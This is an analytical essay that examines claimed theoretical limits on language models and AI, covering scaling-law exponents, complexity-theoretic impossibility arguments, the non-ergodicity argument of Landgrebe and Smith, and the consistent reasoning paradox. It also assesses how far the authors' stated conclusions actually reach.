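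Coveney and Succi also propose a cause for the small exponents. When a network's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, its outputs usually don't. In their view, this enables the network to learn but also tends to produce fat tails, meaning that extreme values are common. Estimating a fat-tailed distribution takes many samples, so errors would persist and accumulate.

Every nonlinear network turns Gaussian inputs into non-Gaussian outputs, even if it makes no errors. For example, a program that correctly squares its input turns a bell curve into a lopsided distribution. Non-Gaussian data are not necessarily hard to learn from either. Die rolls are not Gaussian, yet the error of their average shrinks with an exponent of 1/2, as it does for any distribution with a finite variance.

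Fat tails could slow learning, but Coveney and Succi do not show that transformers produce them. One of their examples, the tanh unit, keeps every output between −1 and 1, so its outputs have no long tails. They also note that ReLU units, which are common in practice and replace negative numbers with zero, help prevent long tails. Their equation for a transformer layer leaves out attention, and they derive no exponent from it. They cite spurious correlations as another cause, but as explained above, the theorems behind that claim do not show that a learner will be misled. Errors can accumulate in long outputs for other reasons, but non-Gaussian outputs are not evidence that they do.

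### The dimension of the data

An older theory relates the exponent to the data's intrinsic dimension $d$, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. Photographs of a lamp that can only turn and dim have an intrinsic dimension of 2, however many pixels they contain. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that the parameter exponent is about $4/d$.

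The reasoning resembles drawing a curve with short straight lines. Suppose a network with $N$ parameters divides the space of possible inputs into about $N$ cells and uses a straight-line approximation in each:

1. In $d$ dimensions, the side of each cell is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$.
2. The error of a straight-line approximation to a smooth function is proportional to the square of that side.
3. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, and so to $N^{-4/d}$.

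Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by 75% for $d=2$, but by only 7% for $d=40$, where the exponent is 0.1.

Succi and colleagues conclude that any data set with a dimension above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1 and is therefore "doomed to unsustainability". But they describe $4/d$ as a lower bound, and a lower bound on the exponent does not rule out a large one. The derivation also concerns an approximation error that falls to zero, so it applies to exponents for the reducible loss, not the total loss. The evidence for language is also weak. Sharma and Kaplan tested the rule mainly on small networks, and they could give only a bound for GPT-type models because estimates of such high dimensions are very uncertain.

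The formula has no term for architecture, which fits some later experiments. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) reports that switching data sets or adding noise to the inputs strongly changed the exponent, while merging the categories a network had to recognise did not.

### Deriving the exponent from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a theory for language. It predicts the data exponent from two measurements of a text, with no adjustable constants, and compares the prediction with the learning curves of trained models.

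The idea is that more data lets a model make use of words further back. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-b}$. A sample of $D$ tokens contains random noise proportional to $D^{-1/2}$, which hides the weaker links. A model can therefore learn links only up to a distance proportional to $D^{1/(2b)}$. Knowing more of the preceding text also makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$. Together these give

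$$\text{data exponent} = \frac{\gamma}{2b}.$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma=0.325$ and $b=0.88$, so four times as much text roughly doubles the usable distance. The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. At those rates, halving the reducible loss would take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia. Transformers trained from scratch on both collections followed the predicted slopes closely.

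This is strong evidence, though only from modest-scale experiments, that the text can determine the slope. The usable distance in those experiments was a few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences, while current models read more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. Both exponents are also well below Besiroglu and colleagues' 0.366, which came from different data and training conditions.

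The formula assumes that a model's architecture lets it quickly learn to use all the words within the usable distance, so that this distance is what limits it. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods that only count short word sequences. They suspect that state-space models satisfy it, but they used one such model, Mamba, only to check the measurement of $\gamma$, and did not compare its learning curve with the prediction. They also describe a possible exception, in which convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, learned artificial languages with a nested structure from less data than transformers did. An architecture with a better slope for natural language therefore remains possible, although the paper describes a "fundamental limit" set by the data set alone.

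### Architecture as a factor in the formula

Majumdar derives exponents for both data and parameters. His theory breaks the links between tokens into patterns and ranks them. The strength of pattern $k$ falls as $k^{-\nu}$, and its contribution to correct predictions falls as $k^{-\mu}$. If $a$ stands for the overhead of an architecture, Theorems 8 and 9 give

$$\text{data exponent} = \frac{\mu-1}{\nu}, \qquad \text{parameter exponent} = \frac{\mu-1}{a(\nu+1)}.$$

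A wasteful architecture, with a large $a$, would thus gain less from additional parameters but just as much from additional data.

$a$ does not appear in the data exponent because Theorem 8 assumes that every model learns each pattern like kernel ridge regression, a classical method with fixed features. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that such methods are a poor guide to language models, because language models learn their features during training. Theorem 8 therefore cannot show whether real architectures differ in how fast they learn from data.

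The formulas are also hard to test because they have three unknowns, $\mu$, $\nu$ and $a$, but only two measured exponents, so some choice of the unknowns fits any pair. Majumdar considers the corrected Chinchilla exponents consistent with $a$ close to 1 and a moderately large $\nu$. But if $a$ is exactly 1, the ratio of the two exponents requires $\nu$ to be about 19. The second-strongest pattern in language would then be around 500,000 times weaker than the strongest, which is hard to believe.

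In Theorem 11, the loss above the floor is the larger of a parameter term and a data term, so extra parameters barely help a model that is short of data. The Chinchilla law adds the two terms instead, so the two laws agree only up to a constant factor, even when the terms are balanced, which is the case Majumdar says the Chinchilla law describes. If both terms are 0.1 bits, for example, Theorem 11 gives 0.1 bits and the Chinchilla law gives 0.2.

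### A slope that neither data nor architecture changes

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue, in contrast, that the exponents are the same for all current language models. In their account, the loss falls with the cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. The loss also falls in inverse proportion to the network's width and to its depth. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to width × width × depth, so width and depth each grow with the cube root of the number of parameters. This gives exponents of 1/3 for data and parameters, and 1/6 for compute.

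Differences between architectures and data sets would then appear only in the coefficients, the constants in front of the power laws. This would still leave much room for improvement. With an exponent of 1/6, an architecture that lowers the coefficient by 20% reaches the same loss with about a quarter of the compute. Liu and Gore also suggest that the number of training steps limits current models more than the supply of new text, so repeated passes over good data could help.

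Their formula fits the published losses of three model families well, but they fixed the exponents in advance, so the fits do not rule out other values. Other evidence suggests that the data affect the exponents. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on texts of increasing complexity, from sequences in which each word depends only on the previous one to natural language. The data exponent changed with the text, although the architecture stayed the same.

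| Theory | Data exponent | Parameter exponent | Role of architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | not covered | about $4/d$ | none in the formula |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | $\gamma/(2b)$ | not covered | it must quickly learn to use nearby words |
| Majumdar | $(\mu-1)/\nu$ | $(\mu-1)/(a(\nu+1))$ | overhead $a$ lowers the parameter exponent |
| Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 1/3 | mainly changes the coefficients |

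None of these theories has been proved for real language models. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the mathematics, notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on architectural details, but that theory only partly explains why. The rigorous results it surveys do not yet cover transformers.

### Experiments with different architectures

Early comparisons suggested that different architectures scale with the same slope. Sharma and Kaplan report that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, improved at a similar rate over a wide range of sizes, and their losses differed by a constant factor.

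*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) provides a closer comparison, between transformers and xLSTM, a modern recurrent architecture whose computing time grows in proportion to the length of the text. At 22 to 550 training tokens per parameter, the fitted exponents were 0.047 to 0.050 for transformers and 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM. Over a hundredfold increase in resources, the difference between exponents of 0.050 and 0.047 changes the loss by less than 2%.

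The evidence on state-space models is less precise. When Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in 2023, they showed that its loss stayed close to that of a strong transformer design from about 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. This suggests that the two architectures have similar slopes over that tenfold range, but their curves could still separate at larger sizes.

Diffusion models are harder to compare. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that the optimal number of parameters and amount of data both grow with the square root of compute, much as in autoregressive models. The loss may still fall at a different rate, because this square-root growth occurs whenever the loss exponents for parameters and data are equal, whether both are 0.1 or both are 0.4.

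The same study reports a higher irreducible loss for diffusion models. A perfect predictor's loss depends only on the text, so the fitted irreducible loss must sometimes include more than the text's own uncertainty. This may be partly because diffusion models usually train on an upper bound of their true loss. An architecture could also add to the irreducible loss if it can't capture some patterns at any size.

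Some experiments do show different slopes, and *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) collects several of them. In networks that predict the forces between atoms, building in the symmetries of physical space changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. Among language models, a transformer that ran its middle layers twice improved faster with compute than one that ran them once, especially on code. The two models also differed in width and attention settings, so the repeated layers may not be the only cause. Wang also cites a comparison of many architectures in which the best design at one size was not the best at another.

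Architecture can therefore change the slope, most clearly when its structure matches that of the task. For ordinary text, the designs compared so far have similar slopes, but these experiments cover a limited range of scales. The xLSTM study used budgets of up to $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations for part of its analysis, more than 100,000 times less than the largest training runs. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) recommends judging a scaling law by how well it predicts the performance of larger models, not just by its fit to models already trained. Few comparisons of architectures have been tested this way at the scale of leading models.

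### Capabilities have risen faster than the loss has fallen

Coveney and Succi cite GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, as an example of diminishing returns. It improved at writing and at expressing empathy but gained little in mathematics and science. Unlike models such as o3, it relied on size rather than special training in reasoning. The example supports the view that size alone brings diminishing returns, but does not show that overall progress was slowing. Through 2026, new models continued to improve at mathematics, programming and long tasks on computers.

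A rough calculation shows that the loss can explain little of this. The research organisation METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of task leading models complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is more than a threefold increase per year. Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold per year. With the corrected exponents, this growth would cut the reducible loss by about a quarter each year. If the error rate per step also fell by a quarter, models could complete tasks only about a third longer each year. These figures are only a rough guide, because loss per token is not the same as error per step and training methods also improved, but they suggest that a small exponent for loss is compatible with fast progress on tasks.

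Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning before an answer. A scaling law for pre-training loss could not have predicted the jump in DeepSeek's mathematics experiment, which needed no new pre-training run. These methods also have diminishing returns. OpenAI's 2024 charts for o1, its first reasoning model, showed accuracy rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain required several times as much compute as the one before.

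Coveney and Succi write that their argument "only considers LLMs" and treat reasoning models as a separate class, but they expect systems built from language models to inherit the same poor scaling. The Towers of Hanoi experiment is a counterexample for one kind of task, because voting made errors extremely rare with little more than three times the computation. Their claim that scientific reliability is intractable may hold for pre-training alone, but not where a system can compare or check its answers with little computation.

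## Can such proofs rule out human-level AI of any design?

Coveney and Succi apply their argument only to language models. Other authors argue that no machine, or no machine that learns from data, can match human intelligence. The best-known theorem of this kind shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples, but it does not show that human behaviour is too hard to learn. An argument about complex systems shows that some guarantees are missing, which is much weaker than showing that human-level AI is impossible. The consistent reasoning paradox applies to every program, but it is compatible with human-level AI because people have the same limitation.

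### Learning human behaviour from examples

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical engineer who tries to build human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. The engineer can collect error-free examples, each pairing a situation $s$ with a behaviour that a person might show in it. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, but the result must be a program $A$ no longer than a fixed limit $K$.

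The standard of success is very low. Let $B$ be the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ the ones that people might show in situation $s$. For situations described by $n$ bits, the method must have a reasonable chance of finding a program with

$$\Pr_s\left[A(s)\in B_s\right] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. If 2 out of 1,000 behaviours suit each situation, $n$ is 100 and the margin is $1/n^2$, the program has to pick a suitable behaviour 0.21% of the time, compared with 0.20% for picking at random.

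Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method can do even this in polynomial time. Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. In this problem, a program receives samples that each pair a string $x$ of $n$ bits with a single bit $y$. It must determine which of two cases holds, given that one of them does: either some efficient program of size at most $k$ always predicts $y$ correctly from $x$, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss.

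A fast method for learning human-like behaviour would solve this problem too:

1. Treat each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as a behaviour, and set $K = k$.
2. Run the learning method on the samples several times.
3. Test the resulting programs on new samples and keep the best one.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

The learning method will eventually find a program that beats chance if a perfect predictor exists, but it cannot find one if no program of the permitted size beats chance.

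Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would give fast solutions to every problem whose answers are easy to check. Because the procedure above relies on random samples and may occasionally fail, the theorem needs the assumption that even fast programs with random numbers can't solve all of these problems. This is stronger than the unproved conjecture that P differs from NP.

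### Does the theorem concern human behaviour?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the examples come from people in the original description, but the proof lets them come from any source that a fast program can sample from. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance need not resemble anything a person does. A method that learns well from human examples but fails on other sources would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's result.

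The same proof would apply if "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels for photographs". It would then show that computers cannot learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although neural networks have done this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every source, which computer scientists had accepted since the 1980s. Some sources are very hard to learn from, such as a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is difficult to reverse. Human behaviour has much more structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and most sentences follow a grammar.

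A learner can exploit such structure through its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn quickly from photographs because they look for the same features everywhere in the image. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would probably have to deal with biases that suit human behaviour, though he does not blame the original proof's error on inductive bias. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal, on a talk by van Rooij states the theorem with the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A suitable inductive bias could be such an assumption.

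Van Rooij and colleagues have a partial answer. Guerzhoy interprets their paper and a social media post by van Rooij as suggesting that it matters that the sources are restricted to those a fast program can sample from. The restriction excludes some sources, but it still allows hash functions and strings of symbols that no person would produce. The paper is also wrong to call its result a lower bound on the real difficulty. It reasons that real engineers lack the perfect data the proof assumes, but the proof also requires the engineer to succeed with every source, which makes the task harder.

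A better repair would identify a human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and no learner can predict the result if the key is secret and the encryption is good. But other people can't predict it either, and an AI that encrypted messages with its own key would be just as human-like. Guerzhoy adds that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and the question remains open.

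Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing systems fail to meet even their low standard and appear human-like only because the tests are too easy. Measured losses contradict this claim for text. A loss of 2.85 bits per token, the fitted value for a model the size of Chinchilla, means that a model sampling its output matches the next token of a human text at least 14% of the time. Picking a token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would succeed about 0.003% of the time. This comparison doesn't refute the theorem itself, which concerns situations of unlimited length.

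### Complex systems and missing guarantees

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a broader argument that covers every machine that runs an algorithm. Their paper *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the thesis of their earlier book against its critics. They argue that computers can only carry out mathematical models, and that mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce human intelligence, because it comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.

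A complex system, in the sense used here, changes over time, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith describe the difficulty in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories.

They illustrate the opposite case with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% per round, but a typical player loses about 5% per round, because one gain and one loss together leave 90% of the original amount. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while the typical player has about 0.5% of their starting wealth.

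The usual guarantees for machine learning assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails because human life is non-ergodic. When the assumption fails, good performance in training does not guarantee good performance later.

But a model without a guarantee may still succeed, and some non-ergodic processes are easy to learn. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and writes down that same result forever. Each history contains only heads or only tails, while the average over many histories is one half, so the process is not ergodic. Yet after one observation, a learner can predict everything that follows. The gamble is also easy to model, as the calculation above shows. Landgrebe and Smith reply that simple examples do not generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but then the proof needs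 a premise beyond non-ergodicity.

Critics have pointed to the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith rightly answer that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right network, or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function.

Another objection draws on David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal quantum computer could simulate every finite physical system, which would include the brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is unproved, and that a simulation would also require the brain's equations, the initial state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, and a description of the environment. Unlike the proofs based on the halting problem, their impossibility claim is about what people can find out, since they do not claim that the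 brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if all this were known.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible history and would not predict an open environment. But a person also lives through only one history and cannot predict everything in it. A simulated brain that coped as well as the original would have human-level intelligence.

The essay also questions the evidence from benchmarks. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and reported in February 2026 that 59.4% had serious flaws and that leading models had seen some of the solutions. Leading models first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks and better protection against such leaks, compared with more than 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a flawed test does not prove that models lack an ability,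 but they predict that models will be unable to handle sequences of tokens missing from their training data. This prediction already looks wrong, because almost every long prompt is such a sequence and the Mathematical Olympiad problems that models solved in 2025 were newly written.

### Does reproducing a behaviour require a model of the brain?

It might still be possible to reproduce what the brain does even if nobody can model it adequately. A pocket calculator adds numbers without modelling how a person adds them. Similarly, Van Rooij and colleagues point out that many algorithms can sort a list, and that brains, computers or even water pipes can carry them out. They use this example to warn psychologists that behaviour does not reveal the mechanism behind it. For the same reason, an engineer who wants to reproduce the behaviour does not have to copy the mechanism.

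Landgrebe and Smith believe that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, because diseases and drugs that disturb only part of the brain's activity still impair its functioning. This shows that the brain depends on its parts, but a machine that works differently may not need the same parts, just as AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without any information about human players.

A conversation is harder to reproduce than a sum because it has no fixed list of right answers. Still, holding a good conversation requires only suitable responses, which people give without a detailed model of each other and everything around them. Such a model might be necessary to predict exactly what a particular person will say next week.

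### The consistent reasoning paradox

Alexander Bastounis and colleagues introduced the consistent reasoning paradox in a 2024 paper, *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. They use "consistent reasoning" to mean the ability to handle the same problem in different words, such as "What is half of six?" and "What is six divided by two?". They prove that a program can always solve certain problems, including some in basic arithmetic, if each comes in one particular wording, but that any program that accepts all equivalent wordings and always answers will be wrong infinitely often.

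A simple version uses the number $\delta$ from the discussion of analog computers, which is $2^{-q}$ if a program $P$ stops after $q$ steps and 0 if it never stops. The question is whether $\delta$ is greater than 0. A program can always answer correctly if $\delta$ is given as a fraction, such as 1/8, but if the same number is specified by the text of $P$, the question becomes the halting problem.

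A designer can still build a consistent system that always answers. Given the text of $P$, the system runs it for up to 30 steps and answers "yes" if it stops and "no" if it does not. Given a fraction, it answers "yes" only if the number is at least $2^{-30}$. Its answer depends only on the number, not on the wording, but it wrongly denies that smaller positive numbers, such as 1/2,147,483,648, are greater than 0. Raising the step limit and lowering the numerical threshold to match would remove some of these errors, but infinitely many would remain.

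If the system says "I don't know" instead of "no", it is never wrong. But to be consistent, it must also say "I don't know" when asked "Is 0 greater than 0?", because a program that never stops also describes 0. No system of any design can avoid this if it is consistent and never wrong. If it answered "no" for 0, it would have to answer "no" for every program that never stops. It would not answer "no" for any program that does stop, because that would be wrong, so its answers would solve the halting problem.

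The paradox applies to every program on a digital computer, whatever its architecture or training. The proofs by Bastounis and colleagues cover randomised algorithms, but not an ideal analog machine that computes with exact real numbers. In the simple version of the paradox, random choices don't help, just as they don't help with the halting problem.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that detecting the errors can be strictly harder than solving the original problems, and that a program may give a correct answer it can't correctly explain. They conclude that a trustworthy system must be able to say "I don't know", which in effect requires it to compute a function that separates the questions it can answer from the ones it can't. They consider this function missing from current AI. As with Imamura's theorem on abstention, the practical question is how often a careful system would have to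 abstain.

### Would the same premises exclude people?

People do not meet the paradox's strict standard of consistency either. Every mathematician knows that 0 is not greater than 0, but if $P$ searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, none yet knows whether $\delta$ is 0. Bastounis and colleagues accept this comparison and conclude that human-like intelligence comes with human-like fallibility. Anyone who uses the paradox to argue against machines alone must hold that people can, in principle, answer every such question correctly.

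The physicist Roger Penrose comes closest to arguing that a proof can rule out human-level AI of any design. According to Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Penrose uses Gödel's theorems to argue that human thought may be a computational process that no Turing machine can carry out. This view requires unknown physics in the brain, and no experiment has confirmed that the brain computes anything a Turing machine cannot.

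Van Rooij and colleagues cannot avoid the problem this way, because they assume for the sake of argument that human thought is computation. Their theorem also applies to any learning method, including the one children use. Children learn to behave like other people within a few years, from a limited number of examples. If the theorem covered human behaviour, this learning would seem to be impossible too.

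The natural reply is that evolution has given children a head start. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, describes a brain full of evolved "tricks, hacks, and heuristics" in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2023), but he also regards humans as proof that thinking machines are possible. In machine learning terms, this head start is an inductive bias. Anyone who uses it to argue that human-level AI is impossible must therefore hold that engineers can't find or copy a bias that works as well, and the theorem gives no reason to think so.

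Guerzhoy applies the same test to evolution. If a physical process produced humans, and no fast process could be expected to do so, he argues that either P equals NP or an extremely unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps one that we observe only because we would not exist otherwise. He finds it more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ.

Evolution may also have succeeded despite intractability, which describes how the computation a problem requires grows with its size. Evolution had to produce brains of only one size, and billions of years and an enormous number of organisms may have been enough for that size, even if the required computation grows exponentially for larger ones. Van Rooij and colleagues could accept this explanation and argue that engineers have far fewer resources, but they would then need an estimate of the computation required at human size, which their theorem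 does not provide. Evolution also did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success does not show how hard it is to learn from them.

Landgrebe and Smith have the most difficulty with this test. They regard the mind as entirely physical and define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation. So by their own account, a physical system can be intelligent in a non-ergodic world. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it.

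Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a computer, unlike a brain, needs a model for everything it does. But a program can respond suitably without being a model of the brain, and training can produce programs that no engineer designed in detail. Landgrebe and Smith count trained networks as models too, and argue that practical skills will remain out of reach because nobody can supply the training data. Yet children learn many of these skills by trying things out, and a robot can similarly collect data by recording the results of its own attempts.

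To exclude machines but not people, Landgrebe and Smith must therefore hold that no design, training method or artificial evolution will ever produce a program that does the brain's work well enough. That is a prediction about future research, and neither non-ergodicity nor the difficulty of modelling the brain proves it.

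## How do authors state the scope of their conclusions?

Authors who argue for limits on language models usually state their assumptions but often omit them from their broadest claims. They then turn a theorem about some inputs into a claim about typical ones, or a result about a network that answers without intermediate steps into a claim about chatbots. Two recent papers go further and argue on conceptual grounds, without a theorem, that current approaches cannot lead to general intelligence.

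### What authors prove and what they claim

In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that "current neural network paradigms" cannot, at any scale, produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) argues that neither scaling alone nor any single architectural advance can produce AGI. The table compares these claims with those of more mathematical papers.

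| Paper | Systems in the theorem or argument | Systems in the abstract | Main assumptions | Limits the authors state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boche and colleagues | every program on a digital computer | deep learning on digital hardware | real-number inputs, available only as approximations; success on every problem of a given size | only inverse problems; other hardware may differ |
| Coveney and Succi | language models that follow the 2020 scaling law | large language models | loss measures error; exponents stay at or below 0.1 | only language models; future AI may avoid the problem |
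| Succi and colleagues | any learner with an exponent of about $4/d$ | current large language models | the $4/d$ rule holds for language | the conclusion depends on that rule |
| Mohsin and colleagues, Theorems 1 to 3 | families of models that a program can list; for halting, every program that always answers | the same | the target may depend on the models, or the task is the halting problem | a correct answer must exist independently of the models |
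| Majumdar, Theorem 1 | any generative model | any model | the model knows about the answer only through the prompt | nobody can observe the ceiling directly |
| Majumdar, Propositions 5 to 7 | autoregressive models | autoregressive generation | later tokens cannot undo an error | other architectures are future work |
| Bui | neural networks as fixed functions | current neural network paradigms | intelligence requires a structure that can reorganise itself | the argument is conceptual |
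| Bakshi | systems that lack any of 23 properties | any single architectural advance; scaling alone | every property is necessary, and none brings the others with it | the list is incomplete, and some entries may prove reducible |

### Several scopes in one paper

Majumdar calls the reliability ceiling "architecture-free" but leaves non-autoregressive architectures to future work. These statements are consistent because they concern different theorems. The ceiling depends only on how much information about the answer reaches the model, so the order in which tokens are generated doesn't affect it. Propositions 5 to 7 track how an error in one token affects later ones, so they assume a model that generates text in sequence. The ceiling applies to a diffusion model whose only information about the answer comes from the prompt, but extending the propositions to that model would require a new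 proof. Majumdar also leaves open whether splitting a task into subtasks slows the accumulation of errors, as it did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment.

Mohsin and colleagues describe the scope of their results in two ways that are harder to reconcile. They call their diagonal theorems "independent of architecture", but introduce the same group of results as limits that "no (present) architecture" can overcome. The word "present" is too narrow for the halting problem, since the theorem also covers every future program. But "independent of architecture" would be too strong for some of their other limits. For example, they attribute models' poor use of long documents partly to how models encode positions and to attention that spreads over too many tokens, and other architectures handle both differently.

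Mohsin and colleagues present all five limitations they describe as consequences of one principle, that failures "scale with capability", but none of their first three theorems measures how failures change as models improve.

The title of Boche and colleagues' paper on digital hardware mentions only deep learning, but their proof applies to any program, with or without a neural network. Their abstract describes inverse problems as including any reconstruction of data from measurements, while the theorem concerns two ways of solving them, basis pursuit and the lasso.

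They correct this in a section on the paper's impact, where they write that the results "only concern this use-case" and are "inherently connected to digital computations". They add that the barrier may be unrelated to the instabilities of today's networks. They can't rule out that a completely new approach to inverse problems would avoid the limits, but they consider this "highly unlikely". They base this judgment on earlier studies that found the same barrier, but those studies examined the same two solution methods and so provide little evidence about a different one.

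### From some inputs to typical inputs

Mohsin and colleagues prove that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, and they describe hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional". But Suzuki and colleagues show that a model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail very rarely in use.

Mohsin and colleagues reason similarly about the halting problem. Because users ask questions such as "Will this loop terminate?", they conclude that the theorem matters in practice. But many of these questions are easy to answer, such as whether a loop that only counts from 1 to 10 will stop. To show that the theorem matters to programmers, they would need to find out how often programmers ask about loops that a model cannot analyse.

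Majumdar criticizes the proofs by Mohsin and colleagues, and the earlier ones by Xu and colleagues, for establishing that failures must occur but not how many to expect on a given task.

### From one model to a whole system

Mohsin and colleagues write that a second language model cannot eliminate the first one's hallucinations, because the diagonal theorem applies to it too. The theorem rules out complete elimination but does not limit how much the second model can reduce errors. If the first model gets one answer in 100 wrong and the second corrects nine out of ten of those errors without adding new ones, one answer in 1,000 is still wrong.

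Coveney and Succi conditionally extend their doubts to agentic AI, in which several models work together and use tools. "Insofar as" such a system depends on components with the weaknesses of language models, they consider a sustainable strategy "highly unlikely". But in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, voting made the system far more reliable than the model it used.

Coveney and Succi themselves give a more favourable example, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to propose variants of a program and an evolutionary algorithm to select the best ones. They write that false starts can be useful in such a system because other components evaluate them. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract, which calls it "intractable by any reasonable measure" to make language models reliable enough for science, unless the abstract is only about language models on their own.

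### From a conditional result to an unconditional one

The abstract's claim also depends on loss measuring error, a condition the abstract omits. In the main text, Coveney and Succi concede that a falling loss does not necessarily mean better predictions, and that slightly wrong guesses about the next word often do no harm. But then a slowly falling loss does not necessarily mean that reliability is improving slowly either. They reply that the difference between loss and error would "melt away" if models had to perform quantitative scientific tasks, but they give no measurements to support this.

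Their forecast varies in strength too. They warn of "degenerative AI", in which errors accumulate and cause further errors, especially when models learn from synthetic data. In the abstract they call this path "very probable". In the conclusion they refer to its "inevitability", although they describe it as "avoidable" in the heading. They seem to expect this outcome if developers continue to rely on scale, and to think that more attention to the structure of a problem could prevent it.

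In the later paper, Succi and colleagues begin by discussing "current" language models and end by extending their conclusion to every data set whose intrinsic dimension exceeds 40. They say this extension depends on Sharma and Kaplan's $4/d$ rule, which they call a "toy-theory" but say they see no reason to doubt. The conclusion would then apply to any learner that follows the rule, including future ones.

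They then add an analogy with turbulent fluids. For rough signals, they replace the rule with

$$\alpha \approx \frac{4h}{d},$$

where $h$ is 1 for a smooth signal and about 1/3 for the velocity of a turbulent flow. With $d = 100$, their rough figure for language models, the exponent would fall from 0.04 to 0.013. They deny any direct connection between language models and turbulence, and they do not measure $h$ for text. The analogy therefore illustrates what roughness would do to the exponent, but it is no evidence that language is rough in this sense.

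### From current architectures to general intelligence

Coveney and Succi treat all language models as one class because, they say, all use the transformer and behave alike. For example, they report that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all chose 27 when asked for a random number between 1 and 50, while xAI's Grok chose 42 first and then 27. Similar training texts could explain this just as well as a shared architecture could, so it is weak evidence that the models also share a scaling exponent. Coveney and Succi do not extend the claim to all AI, and write that the problem need not arise in "all future AI research".

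Bui concludes more broadly that neural networks in their current form cannot achieve AGI. Bui argues that a trained network computes a fixed function from inputs to outputs. Adding parameters makes this function richer but doesn't let the network reorganise its own structure, an ability Bui considers necessary for genuine understanding.

A fixed structure is less restrictive than this suggests. A processor's circuits are fixed, yet it can run any program that fits in memory. A transformer's parameters also stay fixed while its chain of thought changes the text it works from, and in theory it can carry out any polynomial-time computation this way. Bui would need to identify a task that requires changing the network itself, not just its text or external memory.

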